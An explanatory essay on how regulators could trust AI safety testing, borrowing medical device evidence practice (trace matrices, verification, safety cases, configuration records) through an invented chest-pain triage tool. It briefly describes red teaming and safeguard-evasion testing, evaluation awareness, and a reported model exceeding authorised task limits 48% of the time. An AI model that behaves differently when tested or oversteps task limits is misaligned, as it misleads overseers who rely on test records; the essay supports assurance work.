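# What evidence trails a regulator would need to trust AI model safety testing

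## How regulators judge medical software from its records, and how AI models are tested

An evidence trail is a set of linked records that an outsider can use to check a safety claim without having run the tests. Medical device regulators have relied on such trails for decades because they cannot repeat every manufacturer's laboratory work. Governments that want to know whether an AI model is safe now have the same difficulty, because the developer tests the model, sometimes for weeks, and outsiders see a report. Device rules are a natural place to look for a better arrangement because they already cover software, and some medical products now run on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and built into many companies' products.

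As a hypothetical example, a company uses another firm's foundation model to build a chat tool for patients with chest pain. The tool tells each patient to call an ambulance, see a doctor that day or rest. Its worst failure would be to reassure someone who is having a heart attack. In device safety, advice that delays emergency care is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. A rule that chest pain always triggers advice to seek urgent care is a risk control, meaning a measure that lowers the risk.

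### What a device regulator sees

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. For all but lower-risk products, the manufacturer sends the agency a file before sale, and reviewers use it to decide whether the product may be sold. Reviewers can ask for more information at any point, but they seldom run the tests themselves. Inspectors can also visit the company and read the records of its quality system, which is its set of procedures for design, purchasing, testing and correcting problems. After sale, federal regulations require the manufacturer to report to the agency any death or serious injury in which its device played or may have played a part. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, leaves that duty unchanged for products that contain AI.

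The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is the usual explanation for why regulators came to want software records. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died. Earlier machines in the series had hardware interlocks to protect against a wrongly set beam. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection, and the company's safety analysis left out programming errors. When hospitals reported injuries, the company's engineers could not reproduce the problem and replied that an overdose was impossible. A physicist and an operator at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, eventually found that quick corrections at the keyboard triggered the fault. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the best-known investigation in 1993, found that one person had written the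 software and that there was very little documentation. FDA staff who read the company's response to the accidents noted an apparent lack of software specifications and of a test plan. The company had done some testing, but nobody outside it could tell what had been tested.

### The standards behind the file

ISO 14971 is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A manufacturer that follows it identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk from each, puts controls in place and monitors whether they work, from the first idea for the product until its disposal. The manufacturer must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. ISO explains that the standard doesn't specify acceptable levels because they depend on the device and its use. A regulator who reads a risk file therefore sees the company's results alongside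 a threshold the company set itself. The current version is the third edition, *Medical devices* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025.

IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the way a company develops and maintains medical software. It dates from 2006. The amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), revised the safety classes that decide how much of the standard applies to a product:

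- Class A is for software that cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or whose risk is acceptable once controls outside the software count.
- Class B is for software whose risk remains unacceptable after those outside controls, where the possible harm is less than serious injury.
- Class C is for the same situation where the possible harm is death or serious injury.

The chest-pain tool would start in class C. Its maker could add a control outside the software, such as a nurse who calls back every patient within ten minutes, and then reclassify the tool.

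A second edition of IEC 62304 has been in development for years. The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, reported in July 2026 that the committee had worked through just under 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was about to issue another. The official forecast for publication is October 2028, though the institute thinks 2029 may be more realistic. According to *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a guide by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, the proposal replaces the three classes with two levels and covers AI only in a guidance annex that adds no requirements. Until the new edition is published, the 2015 version, which predates all foundation models, remains current.

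Since 2 February 2026, US manufacturers have worked under the Quality Management System Regulation, which adopts the international standard ISO 13485:2016 by reference. FDA regards the old and new requirements as substantially similar, but companies can no longer withhold their internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews from inspectors. FDA's question-and-answer page, *Quality Management System Regulation*, confirms that inspectors may read all of these, including records from before the change. This access matters when a product's most important component comes from a supplier, as the chest-pain tool's does. A certificate of conformity to ISO 13485 does not exempt a manufacturer from inspection.

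FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) describes what the file should contain. It is guidance, so a company may satisfy the law in another way. FDA distinguishes two levels of documentation, Basic and Enhanced, and recommends Enhanced where a flaw in the software could present a probable risk of death or serious injury. Manufacturers are expected to assess that risk as if no risk controls existed. The nurse's involvement might lower the chest-pain tool by a class under IEC 62304, but it does not affect the FDA level, so the tool would need Enhanced documentation.

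Both levels include a description of the software, the risk management file, the requirements and diagrams of how the parts fit together. The company also supplies test protocols with expected and observed results, a history of the versions it tested, and a list of known faults it has not fixed, with an assessment of how each could affect a patient. At the Enhanced level, it adds the detailed design and the tests of the software's smaller parts. Identifiers connect each hazard to its controls and tests, often in a table called a trace matrix. FDA warns that a design file compiled after the work is done could raise doubts about whether the company controls its design process.

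### Verification and validation

Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that the output of a development phase meets the requirements for that phase. Validation, as FDA defines it, establishes that the software's specifications fit users' needs and the intended use, and that the software can meet its requirements consistently. Suppose the chest-pain tool has a written requirement to answer every message mentioning chest pain with advice to seek urgent care. Engineers who send it five hundred such messages and check the replies are verifying it. Validating it involves establishing whether it works for patients. A tool that passes every check of the written requirement could still fail patients who write about indigestion or a weight on the ribs, who misspell their messages, or who read the right advice but don't follow it because the wording is vague.

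IEC 62304 does not cover validation or final release, even for a device that consists entirely of software. A company could therefore follow the standard fully and not yet have shown anything about how its device affects patients.

Validating software also takes more than testing. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) lists planning, traceability and configuration management (keeping track of which version of each part is in use) alongside testing among the activities that support a conclusion that software is validated. Nobody can test every input to a sizable program, but seeing how carefully the company worked gives a reviewer some reason for confidence about the untested inputs.

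### How testers evaluate a foundation model

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, run to support a decision about its safety. Developers run many evaluations themselves, and outside bodies run others. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods of the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, which wrote it before February 2025 under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute. Models have advanced a great deal since then, but the basic methods are a useful introduction to the field.

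The quickest method is to give the model a set of questions and grade its answers. Open answers reveal more than multiple-choice ones but are harder to grade, so a second model grades them against a rubric written by experts in the subject. The testers calibrate this second model with scores from human experts. For the chest-pain tool, the question set might be several hundred invented patients, each with advice that cardiologists had agreed on beforehand.

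In agent tasks, testers give the model a job with many steps. They also give it software, called scaffolding, that supplies tools, a prompting procedure and some help in recovering from errors. The institute often used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find an item hidden in a target computer system. Finding the item proves success, so a computer can score the exercise.

In expert probing, or red teaming, specialists spend time with a model to explore how much it would help with something harmful. Some work through a scenario with defined steps, such as those of a particular crime. Others start with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. Red teaming takes a lot of human effort, so it covers less ground, and the AI Security Institute noted that testers usually try each scenario only once. In safeguard tests, testers probe the protection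 around the model by trying to trick it into answering requests it should refuse. Human studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

All these results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or extra training. A model that fails a task may pass it with better instructions. The institute conceded that it was still far from being able to claim that its tests brought out everything a determined user might get from a model. Time was part of the problem. It planned to run automated tests within a few days, follow up worrying results with a week or two of closer work, and reserve full red teaming and human studies, which can take several weeks, for the most serious cases. It warned against drawing strong claims from the automated tests alone, and thought the science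 too young for any evaluation to certify a system as safe.

Developers publish their test results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that normally comes out with the model. They began doing this voluntarily, and some laws now require similar reports. A system card is the closest thing AI has to a device file, though developers have had far more freedom to choose what goes into it.

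Device reviewers and AI testers also mostly look for different things. A device reviewer wants to know how often a product fails an ordinary patient, while much AI evaluation tries to find the most a model can do, because the worry is that someone will use it to cause harm. A model might pass a cardiology examination and still, one time in two hundred, tell a person having a heart attack to lie down. A tester trying to find the model's best performance has little reason to look for that reply.

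### What device rules take for granted

FDA has not settled how to treat products like the chest-pain tool. Its guidance on AI-enabled devices remains a draft, and the agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the lower-priority B-list. In August FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with questions about risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. It proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how consequential a wrong output would be. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the idea but calls for refinements. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported hundreds of comments from patients, providers and companies. A draft international standard,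 published in Germany as DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), was open for comment until 24 September.

The existing rules suit products with certain properties, each of which foundation models may lack. One property is a stated use. FDA sets the level of documentation by the risks a device poses in its intended use, and the requirements and tests follow from that use. The chest-pain tool has a stated use, but the model underneath it serves thousands of purposes, and a patient can just as easily ask the tool about her husband's pills. It is therefore unclear how much a test of the model can count as evidence about the tool.

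Device rules also depend on manufacturers being able to list hazards. A risk file covers known and foreseeable hazards, including foreseeable misuse. An infusion pump can deliver too much of a drug, too little, or the right amount at the wrong time, and engineers can work through such a list. A program that can produce any sentence has no comparable list, and an unlisted hazard has no control or test.

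A device file also connects its tests to numbered releases of the software. But the chest-pain tool may change even when the device maker's own code doesn't, because the model's owner updates the model or someone edits a line of its instructions. A reviewer would need to know which model and instructions were tested, and whether patients are still using the same ones.

IEC explicitly aims for repeatable results, and its standard calls for a test record with the software version, configuration, date and person responsible so that somebody else can repeat the test. Foundation models usually choose their words partly at random, and testers can adjust the amount of randomness. The same question may produce good advice in one run and bad advice in the next, even when nothing has changed. A single run is therefore weak evidence, and it is an open question how many runs a record should include and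 how it should account for the failures among them.

The last assumption is that the product behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, which hardly needed stating for pumps and scanners. A language model may detect from a question's wording that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. The test records could then be complete, with every entry true, and still misrepresent how the tool will behave when a patient with chest pain uses it.

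## The link from each hazard to a test

A reviewer can use the trace matrix in a device file to look up any hazard to the patient and see what the manufacturer did about it, or to look up a test and see why it was run. The chain in each row comes partly from ISO 14971 and partly from IEC 62304.

The chain begins with a hazard. An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and it can push too fast. That potential exists even while the pump sits in a cupboard. A hazardous situation arises when a person comes within its reach, as when a nurse starts a pump at ten times the right rate. Harm is the injury that may follow. If the drug is an opioid, the patient may stop breathing. ISO 14971 separates the three because many people go through a hazardous situation unhurt. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and manufacturers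 often split the probability into two factors:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. If the tenfold error happens in one infusion in 10,000 and injures one in five of the patients it affects, harm occurs in one infusion in 50,000.

The manufacturer then chooses a risk control. Under ISO 14971, the first choice is to design the hazard out, the second is to add a protective measure such as an alarm, and the last is to rely on warnings or training. If software carries out the control, engineers write a software requirement precise enough to test. They run the test, record the result, estimate the remaining risk and compare it with the threshold the company set at the start. The standard requires evidence that the control is present in the product and that it lowers the risk, since an alarm that sounds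 on time in the laboratory may still go unheard on a noisy ward.

### A matrix for an infusion pump

This matrix is invented, and far shorter than a real one.

| Hazard and hazardous situation | Harm | Risk control | Software requirement | Test and result | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1. Too much drug: a nurse types 100 ml an hour instead of 10 | Patient stops breathing | Upper limit for each drug | R1. Refuse any rate above the limit for the selected drug | T1. Rates below, at and above all 60 limits; pump refused every rate above a limit | Nurse selects the wrong drug; acceptable |
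| H2. Air in the line: a bubble moves towards the vein | Air blocks a blood vessel | Bubble detector stops the pump | R2. Stop within one second of the detector's signal | T2. 100 bubbles of set sizes; pump stopped in time for all | Bubbles too small to detect; acceptable |
| H3. Too little drug: the battery runs out while porters move the patient | Blood pressure collapses | Low-battery alarm | R3. Sound the alarm 30 minutes before power runs out | None | Unknown |
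| None | None | None | R4. Dim the screen at night | T4. 20 trials; screen dimmed in all | None |

A reader going from left to right sees that H3 has a control and a requirement but no test. A folder of test reports would not show this, because every report in it records a pass.

A reviewer who traces T4 backward finds a requirement about a dim screen, but no hazard linked to that requirement. The feature may be a harmless convenience. But a nurse could misread the rate on a dim screen, and in that case the reviewer has found a hazard that the engineers left off their list.

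For software that can contribute to a hazardous situation, IEC 62304 requires more detailed links. They connect the situation to the part of the program involved, that part to a specific cause, the cause to a control, and the control to evidence that it works. In H1, the part is the code that compares the typed rate with the limit, and the cause might be a misplaced decimal point. If an engineer rewrites that code, they can use the links to see that T1 should be repeated.

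A full matrix gives the reviewer a short list of places to look, but it doesn't prove that the pump is safe, because T1 could be a badly designed test. The matrix works for a pump because a pump has fairly few hazards, each requirement describes something engineers can measure, and the test measures that same thing.

### The same matrix for the chest-pain tool

Italics mark the entries that the tool's maker cannot fill as firmly as the pump's. The figures are again invented.

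| Hazard and hazardous situation | Harm | Risk control | Software requirement | Test and result | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1. False reassurance: a patient having a heart attack asks whether to rest | Heart damage or death | Instruction to the model: chest pain always triggers advice to seek urgent care | *Advise urgent care whenever a message describes chest pain* | *500 written messages; correct advice in 498* | *Unknown for other wordings* |
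| C2. False alarm: a patient with a strained muscle asks the same question | Needless emergency tests; an ambulance unavailable to someone else | *None; the control for C1 makes this worse* | *Recognise when urgent care is unnecessary* | *Medical examination questions; 94% correct* | *Unknown* |
| C3. Lost warning: over ten messages the patient blames lunch, and the tool agrees | Heart damage or death | *Instruction to repeat the warning* | *Keep the advice unless new facts justify a change* | *40 scripted conversations; advice held in 37* | *Unknown for other conversations* |
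| *C4. Harmful advice of a kind nobody has thought of* | *Unknown* | *None* | *None* | *Red teaming; two new problems found* | *Unknown* |

C2 exposes a conflict in the tool's main safety rule. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a control creates new risks, and a rule that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital does. Testing can't determine how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one false reassurance, so the maker has to decide.

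In the pump's matrix, a test without a hazard is unusual, and someone should explain it. In C4, the missing hazard is deliberate because the red team searches for problems without a list. Each problem it finds should become a new row with its own control and test.

Unlike the pump's, the remaining-risk column for an AI model can include an estimated failure rate. IEC advises manufacturers of ordinary software to set the probability of a software failure at 1, because engineers have no agreed way to estimate how often a hidden fault will cause a failure. When a model chooses its words partly at random, testers can estimate its failure rate by running the same messages repeatedly, but the estimate applies only to those messages.

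### Why the hazard list stays open

The pump's T1 needed 180 entries, three for each of 60 limits. Suppose ten symptoms matter to the chest-pain tool, and a patient either omits each one or describes it in one of five ways. That allows 6¹⁰ different messages, about 60 million, not counting misspellings or follow-up messages. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes FDA's view that its traditional approach, extensive testing of a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may be impractical for generative AI because the range is too large.

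Sixty million wordings of one hazard would still fit in one row. It is harder to know which hazards need rows. The maker might foresee the question about a husband's pills, but it cannot show that it has foreseen the other hazards.

### Requirements with no part of the model behind them

The finer links in IEC 62304 assume that engineers can point to the part of the program that carries out each requirement. But the chest-pain rule is a line of text in the model's instructions, and whether the model follows it depends on billions of numerical weights, the rest of the instructions and everything the patient has written so far. Engineers cannot inspect the part of the model that handles chest pain as they can inspect the code behind R1. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, conclude that for many AI systems nobody can explain the inner mechanism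 in a way that engineers would accept as proof of safety. The evidence has to come from tests, statistics and structured argument.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in AI agents, which plan and act over many steps. It maps 262 papers on how people test such systems and sets out five mismatches with classical software testing, two of which bear directly on the matrix. First, failures often arise from interactions among the model, its memory, its tools and its users, so the whole system can fail even when every component passes its tests. Second, a classical requirement pairs an input with an output, whereas a goal such as "escalate appropriately" is partial and depends on context. The mismatches are the paper's own framework and do not follow from its counts of papers, but they fit the chest-pain tool well. In C3, each reply may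 look reasonable by itself, and the danger appears only over the whole conversation.

### Whether the benchmark measures the hazard

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. In row C2, the maker has attached a benchmark of medical examination questions to the hazard of false alarms. These questions clearly set out the patient's age, history and test results, usually with a list of possible answers, so they test whether a model can name a condition from complete information. A real patient might write only that she feels odd after climbing the stairs, and the hazard depends on whether the model can judge urgency from that little information. The 94% score may therefore be accurate without measuring the hazard. A reviewer who checked only that every row had a test would still pass C2.

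A test has construct validity if it measures what its users take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examines the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. After screening the proceedings of leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, a team of 29 expert reviewers read and annotated 445 articles about these benchmarks. They found recurring weaknesses in how the articles defined the thing to be measured, chose tasks to represent it and scored the answers. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. The paper offers eight recommendations and a checklist.

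The review covers benchmarks in academic articles, so its percentages don't apply to a device company's private tests. But companies do reuse academic benchmarks, and a maker that links one to a hazard also inherits its weaknesses. Based on the checklist, a device reviewer could also ask what the maker claims this row measures and why these tasks represent it.

Psychologists have long checked their tests in two further ways, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts for 56 AI benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a test of urgent-care advice ranked twenty models in almost the same order as a general medical examination, it would probably be measuring medical knowledge rather than the ability to give urgent-care advice.

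The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead starts with the purpose of the test. In August, NIST (2026) released a draft, AI 200-2, describing a method called the TEVV-Athlon, after "test, evaluation, verification and validation". According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), an organisation begins with its own objectives and works through four stages to an assessment made up of several events. Each event produces data on a concept the organisation wants to measure. This resembles reading a trace matrix from left to right, with the concept in place of the hazard. In another draft, AI 800-2, NIST treats automated benchmarks as useful when time or expertise is short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

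Even so, a proxy is not equal to the hazard. The maker of the chest-pain tool cannot induce heart attacks in volunteers to test the tool's advice, so it has to use a proxy. But it can write down why it expects the proxy to resemble real patients' messages, and a reviewer can dispute that reasoning.

### Writing requirements at the model's boundary

One way to address these problems is to treat the model as a sealed component and write requirements for what enters and leaves it, rather than for what happens inside. The chest-pain tool could let the model talk with the patient but allow only three final recommendations, each in wording that doctors have approved: call an ambulance, see a doctor today, or rest. Ordinary software would enforce this restriction, and engineers could test that software as they test a pump.

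UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025 and now on the market, has something like this design. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes it in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, with clinicians supervising it.

The boundary removes one class of hazards, because the tool can no longer recommend a treatment invented on the spot. It does less for C1, because something still has to choose among the three recommendations. A word filter that looks for "chest pain" will miss a patient who writes about a weight on his ribs, and using a language model to catch him brings back the original uncertainty. A tighter boundary also gives up more of the flexible conversation that was presumably why the maker chose a foundation model.

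FDA's current thinking also favors testing the finished product. The law firm WSGR reads the agency's August discussion paper as focusing on the device patients will use, because its instructions, reference material, safeguards and screen design all affect how it performs. A good score for the foundation model alone would probably not show that the chest-pain tool is competent.

### Better ways to look for hazards

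A manufacturer can use ISO/TS 24971-2, a draft technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning, as a starting point for its hazard list (ISO, 2025). Voting on the final draft closed on 20 November 2025, and it moved to the publication stage the next day, but catalogues still listed it as unpublished in June 2026. The draft covers risks from data management, bias, information security, training and testing. More than half of its pages are annexes, which contain examples of hazardous situations, prompts for identifying hazards and advice on devices that act with some autonomy.

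The specification doesn't change the requirements of ISO 14971, so a maker that used it would still produce the same kind of risk file, but with a better-informed list of hazards. Its examples should help with familiar problems, such as training data that under-represents older women, but they can't include every question a patient might ask a chat tool.

Bisconti and Galisai propose a hazard analysis organized by cause: failures of the system's function, problems with data, problems in users' interaction with the system, and deliberate misuse. Where nobody can estimate how likely a hazard is, testers would build scenarios from known types of failure and regularly add new ones. This approach is practical, although the list of scenarios will never be complete.

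Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, later developed a more systematic method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and with what feedback. They then take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe in four ways. For the chest-pain tool's advice to call an ambulance, the four would be:

- The tool fails to give the advice to someone having a heart attack.
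- It gives the advice to someone who doesn't need it.
- It gives the advice too late, perhaps after nine questions about diet.
- It withdraws the advice too soon, because the patient objects.

The analysts then ask what could cause each of these. A team listing wrong answers would find the failures in the first two items but could easily miss the late warning, because the advice itself is correct.

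Simon Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI in 2025. He took a published sketch of a safety argument for a company that uses an AI agent it doesn't fully trust, listed unsafe control actions and traced some of them to their causes. He found that the method could reveal causes that an unstructured analysis might miss. His study covers one scenario and doesn't measure how many hazards the analysis missed. STPA is thorough only about what is in the analysts' diagram, so it suits the chest-pain tool, with its known users and small set of recommendations, better than a foundation model that serves thousands of purposes.

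### FDA's risk grid and ten benchmark elements

FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance, and the agency says the paper sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications.

Its scheme sorts devices on a grid. The horizontal axis shows independence, from information that leaves the decision to the user, through advice that directs an action and software that acts under a clinician's supervision, to software that acts alone. The vertical axis runs from limited to severe consequences. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares these axes with probability and severity in ISO 14971, reasoning that harm becomes more probable as human oversight decreases.

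FDA's own examples include the chest-pain tool's central question, whether to go to the emergency department. Innolitics reports that the agency places this advice high on the grid, even though the software only supplies information, and places advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy low. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't move a product down if its advice directs the patient to act. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA sees directiveness as a continuum, since a conversation can begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions. The agency is also considering whether tools for patients carry greater risk, because patients are less able to judge an answer. It has safety concerns about over-escalation as well as under-escalation, so row C2 belongs in the matrix.

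FDA is considering an approach to testing before sale that it compares to how medicine assesses doctors. A device would first go through benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation, which might use past patients' messages, trained actors or a prospective study. Lenz says these two steps are essentially verification and validation. The paper lists ten benchmark elements, and a manufacturer would choose among them based on the device's use and risk.

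| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising danger and escalating | Time taken to escalate as a case develops; too much reassurance; too little or too much escalation |
| S.2 Staying within scope | Resistance to trick prompts, emotional pressure and gradual drift; refusing too often also counts as failure |
| S.3 Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information; deferring to clinicians |
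| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, reasons to avoid a drug, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| E.2 Gathering and analysing information | Useful follow-up questions; settling on an explanation too early |
| E.3 Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| E.4 Communication | Wording that patients understand, empathy, coercive language, excessive trust in the device |
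| R.1 Reliability | Repeated runs, rewordings, order of information, long conversations |
| R.2 Performance across groups | Differences by demographics, dialect, accent and literacy |
| A.1 Acting as an agent | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human approval before irreversible steps |

Comparing the elements with the chest-pain matrix shows some gaps in the matrix. S.1 covers C1 and C2, and R.1 covers much of C3. But no row matches R.2, so the maker has apparently not considered patients who describe their pain in dialect or read poorly. No row matches E.4 either, though a patient who misunderstands correct advice may stay at home. The elements are a useful check on the hazard list, and more useful for this tool than a general catalogue because FDA wrote them for medical conversations.

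They do not supply requirements. Under "Recognising danger and escalating", one company might write twenty strict tests and another might write three easy ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the idea of general competency and wants tests of the specific tasks a device must perform, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. It also argues that the grid gives manufacturers and reviewers no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. If so, two companies could place similar tools differently. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA does not say how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

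Lenz's objection matters most for the trace matrix. Acceptance criteria, the results a device must reach to pass, should come from design inputs, the written statements of what the device must do, for whom and under what conditions. FDA acknowledges that generative AI gives varied outputs and may keep changing, but never discusses how a manufacturer should write design inputs for such a product. Lenz suggests that this question should come before any discussion of risk or testing.

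The objection is strong. Suppose the company runs the S.1 benchmark and the chest-pain tool escalates correctly in 97% of cases. If the company didn't write down a criterion beforehand, it can choose 95% after seeing the result, and the row will look complete. To guard against this, ISO's draft says acceptance criteria should be set at the start of concept development, before anyone trains the model. This timing doesn't help the company decide what the number should be.

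FDA's paper partly answers this. For open-ended outputs, it suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. WSGR notes that the agency also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would have received without it. The chest-pain tool's maker could therefore write: "On the same messages, the tool shall miss no more heart attacks than an experienced triage nurse, and shall send no more than one and a half times as many other patients to hospital." Engineers could test that, but someone would still have to justify the choice of nurse, messages and ratio, and a company acting alone has an incentive to make choices that favor its tool.

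Bisconti and Galisai would give that job to standards for each field of use. General AI standards would define the methods, and a medical profile would set the thresholds, such as the minimum share of emergencies a triage tool must catch in a population with a stated rate of emergencies. No such profile governs the chest-pain tool yet.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one, whereas a trace matrix starts from hazards. Safety cases are established in several dangerous industries, and FDA has recommended them for infusion pumps since 2014.

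For the chest-pain tool, the main claim might be that patients having a heart attack seek help at least as soon with the tool as they would after calling a nurse line. That would rest on three smaller claims: the tool recognises the descriptions these patients give, the patients understand and follow its advice, and the version in use is the one the company tested. Each claim needs its own evidence. For the first, that might include a random sample of real messages from people who later proved to have had a heart attack. Nobody would have to list every wording or cause of error in advance, because the sample would contain the common ones in roughly their natural proportions.

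This is an advantage over the matrix, but a random sample will probably miss a rare failure and can only represent the population it came from. Sampling replaces the requirement for a complete list with an assumption that future patients will resemble past ones. A good safety case includes that assumption explicitly so that reviewers can challenge it.

Some safety cases for frontier models argue that no further safeguard is necessary because tests show that the model can't do the harmful thing. This argument is little use for the chest-pain tool because the tool's main hazard is failing to help patients, and evidence of what a model can't do doesn't show that it will help.

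Safety cases can also become exercises in persuasion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that a competent one would have prevented the loss. He found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They looked for support for that assumption and left many hazards open or unclassified.

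Bisconti and Galisai recommend assurance cases, a broader family that includes safety cases, but they think AI needs an agreed template and vocabulary so that assessors can challenge the logic. They also recommend that providers publish a statement of which functions they have tested and which interactions they have not, with a schedule for extending the coverage. The maker of the chest-pain tool might disclose that nobody has yet tested conversations longer than twenty messages or patients who write in Spanish. A reviewer could then limit the tool's approved use to the tested conditions, or ask for the missing tests before sale.

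## The record of exactly what was tested

Tests of the chest-pain tool are useful evidence only if patients use the version the company tested. Device makers establish this through configuration management. They give every part of their software a name and version, list which versions belong together and control changes to the list. The list for a particular test is the configuration record.

IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to identify each item uniquely, including parts they bought, and to keep a history of the versions in each release. They must also document how they built the released software and archive a copy. For the infusion pump, the record might list version 4.2.1 of the control program, version 2.0 of the file of drug limits, the operating system and the tools used to build the program. The file of limits matters as much as the program. If the engineers tested a file with limits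 for 60 drugs and a hospital's pumps hold an older one with limits for 52, the test doesn't show how those pumps handle the other eight drugs.

In its 2023 guidance on software files, the FDA asks manufacturers for a history of tested versions that ends with the released version. If the last version tested differs from the released one, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe each difference and assess how it could affect safety.

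### What the list must hold for an AI model

The chest-pain tool needs a longer list, because changing a sentence of its instructions or a numerical setting can alter its advice as much as new code can. The entries in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry for the chest-pain tool | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Name, release date, fingerprint of each file | Two different models can share a name |
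| Serving software and hardware | Program 3.1, 8-bit weights, type and number of chips | Differences in rounding can change the words |
| System instructions | Full text, version 17 | One deleted sentence could remove the chest-pain rule |
| Tools and reference material | Ambulance-number lookup 2.0; triage guideline of March 2026 | The tool may rely on an outdated guideline |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.5; medium reasoning effort; longest reply 400 tokens | They change how often an unlikely answer appears |
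| Safeguards | Output filter 1.4, with its threshold | Testers may have switched it off |
| Surrounding software | Keeps the last 20 messages and summarises older ones | An early symptom may drop out of a long conversation |
| The test itself | Message set 6; grading model and its instructions; scoring program 2.2 | A more lenient grader raises the score |

Temperature is the setting that controls randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token a score, z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature, T:

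P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the tool has written "You should" and has only two candidates for the next word: "call", with a score of 2, and "rest", with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, it writes "rest" 12% of the time. At 0.5, it writes "rest" 1.8% of the time. At zero, it always picks the higher-scoring word, "call". A company that tested at zero and sold the tool at 1 would have missed most of the bad advice.

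The record needs an entry for safeguards because testers often switch them off to see what the model alone would do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, reports a test of whether models exceed the limits of a task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", while GPT-6 Astra never did. The sentence reporting these results doesn't make clear whether Astra also ran without safeguards, which one line in a configuration record would show.

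The record also needs to include the test's version, since the test's owners may correct questions or change the scoring. If a second model grades the answers, the record needs separate entries for that model's weights, instructions and settings.

A list of approved versions does not prove that testers used them. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), identifiers in the record of each run would settle whether a deployed agent is the documented one. The identifiers cover the model, the descriptions of its tools and every control on its actions, and an auditor can match them against the versions in force. For the chest-pain tool, the test software should therefore write the identifiers into each result automatically, because an engineer who adds them from memory a week later may list the version she meant to test instead of the one she tested.

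### A fingerprint for the weights

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a public calculation produces from a file. The widely used SHA-256 calculation produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string, and changing a single weight in a model file produces a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to make a second file with the same hash or to recover the weights from the hash. A developer can therefore give a regulator the hash without revealing the model. Large models are stored in many files, so the developer can hash each file and then hash the list of results.

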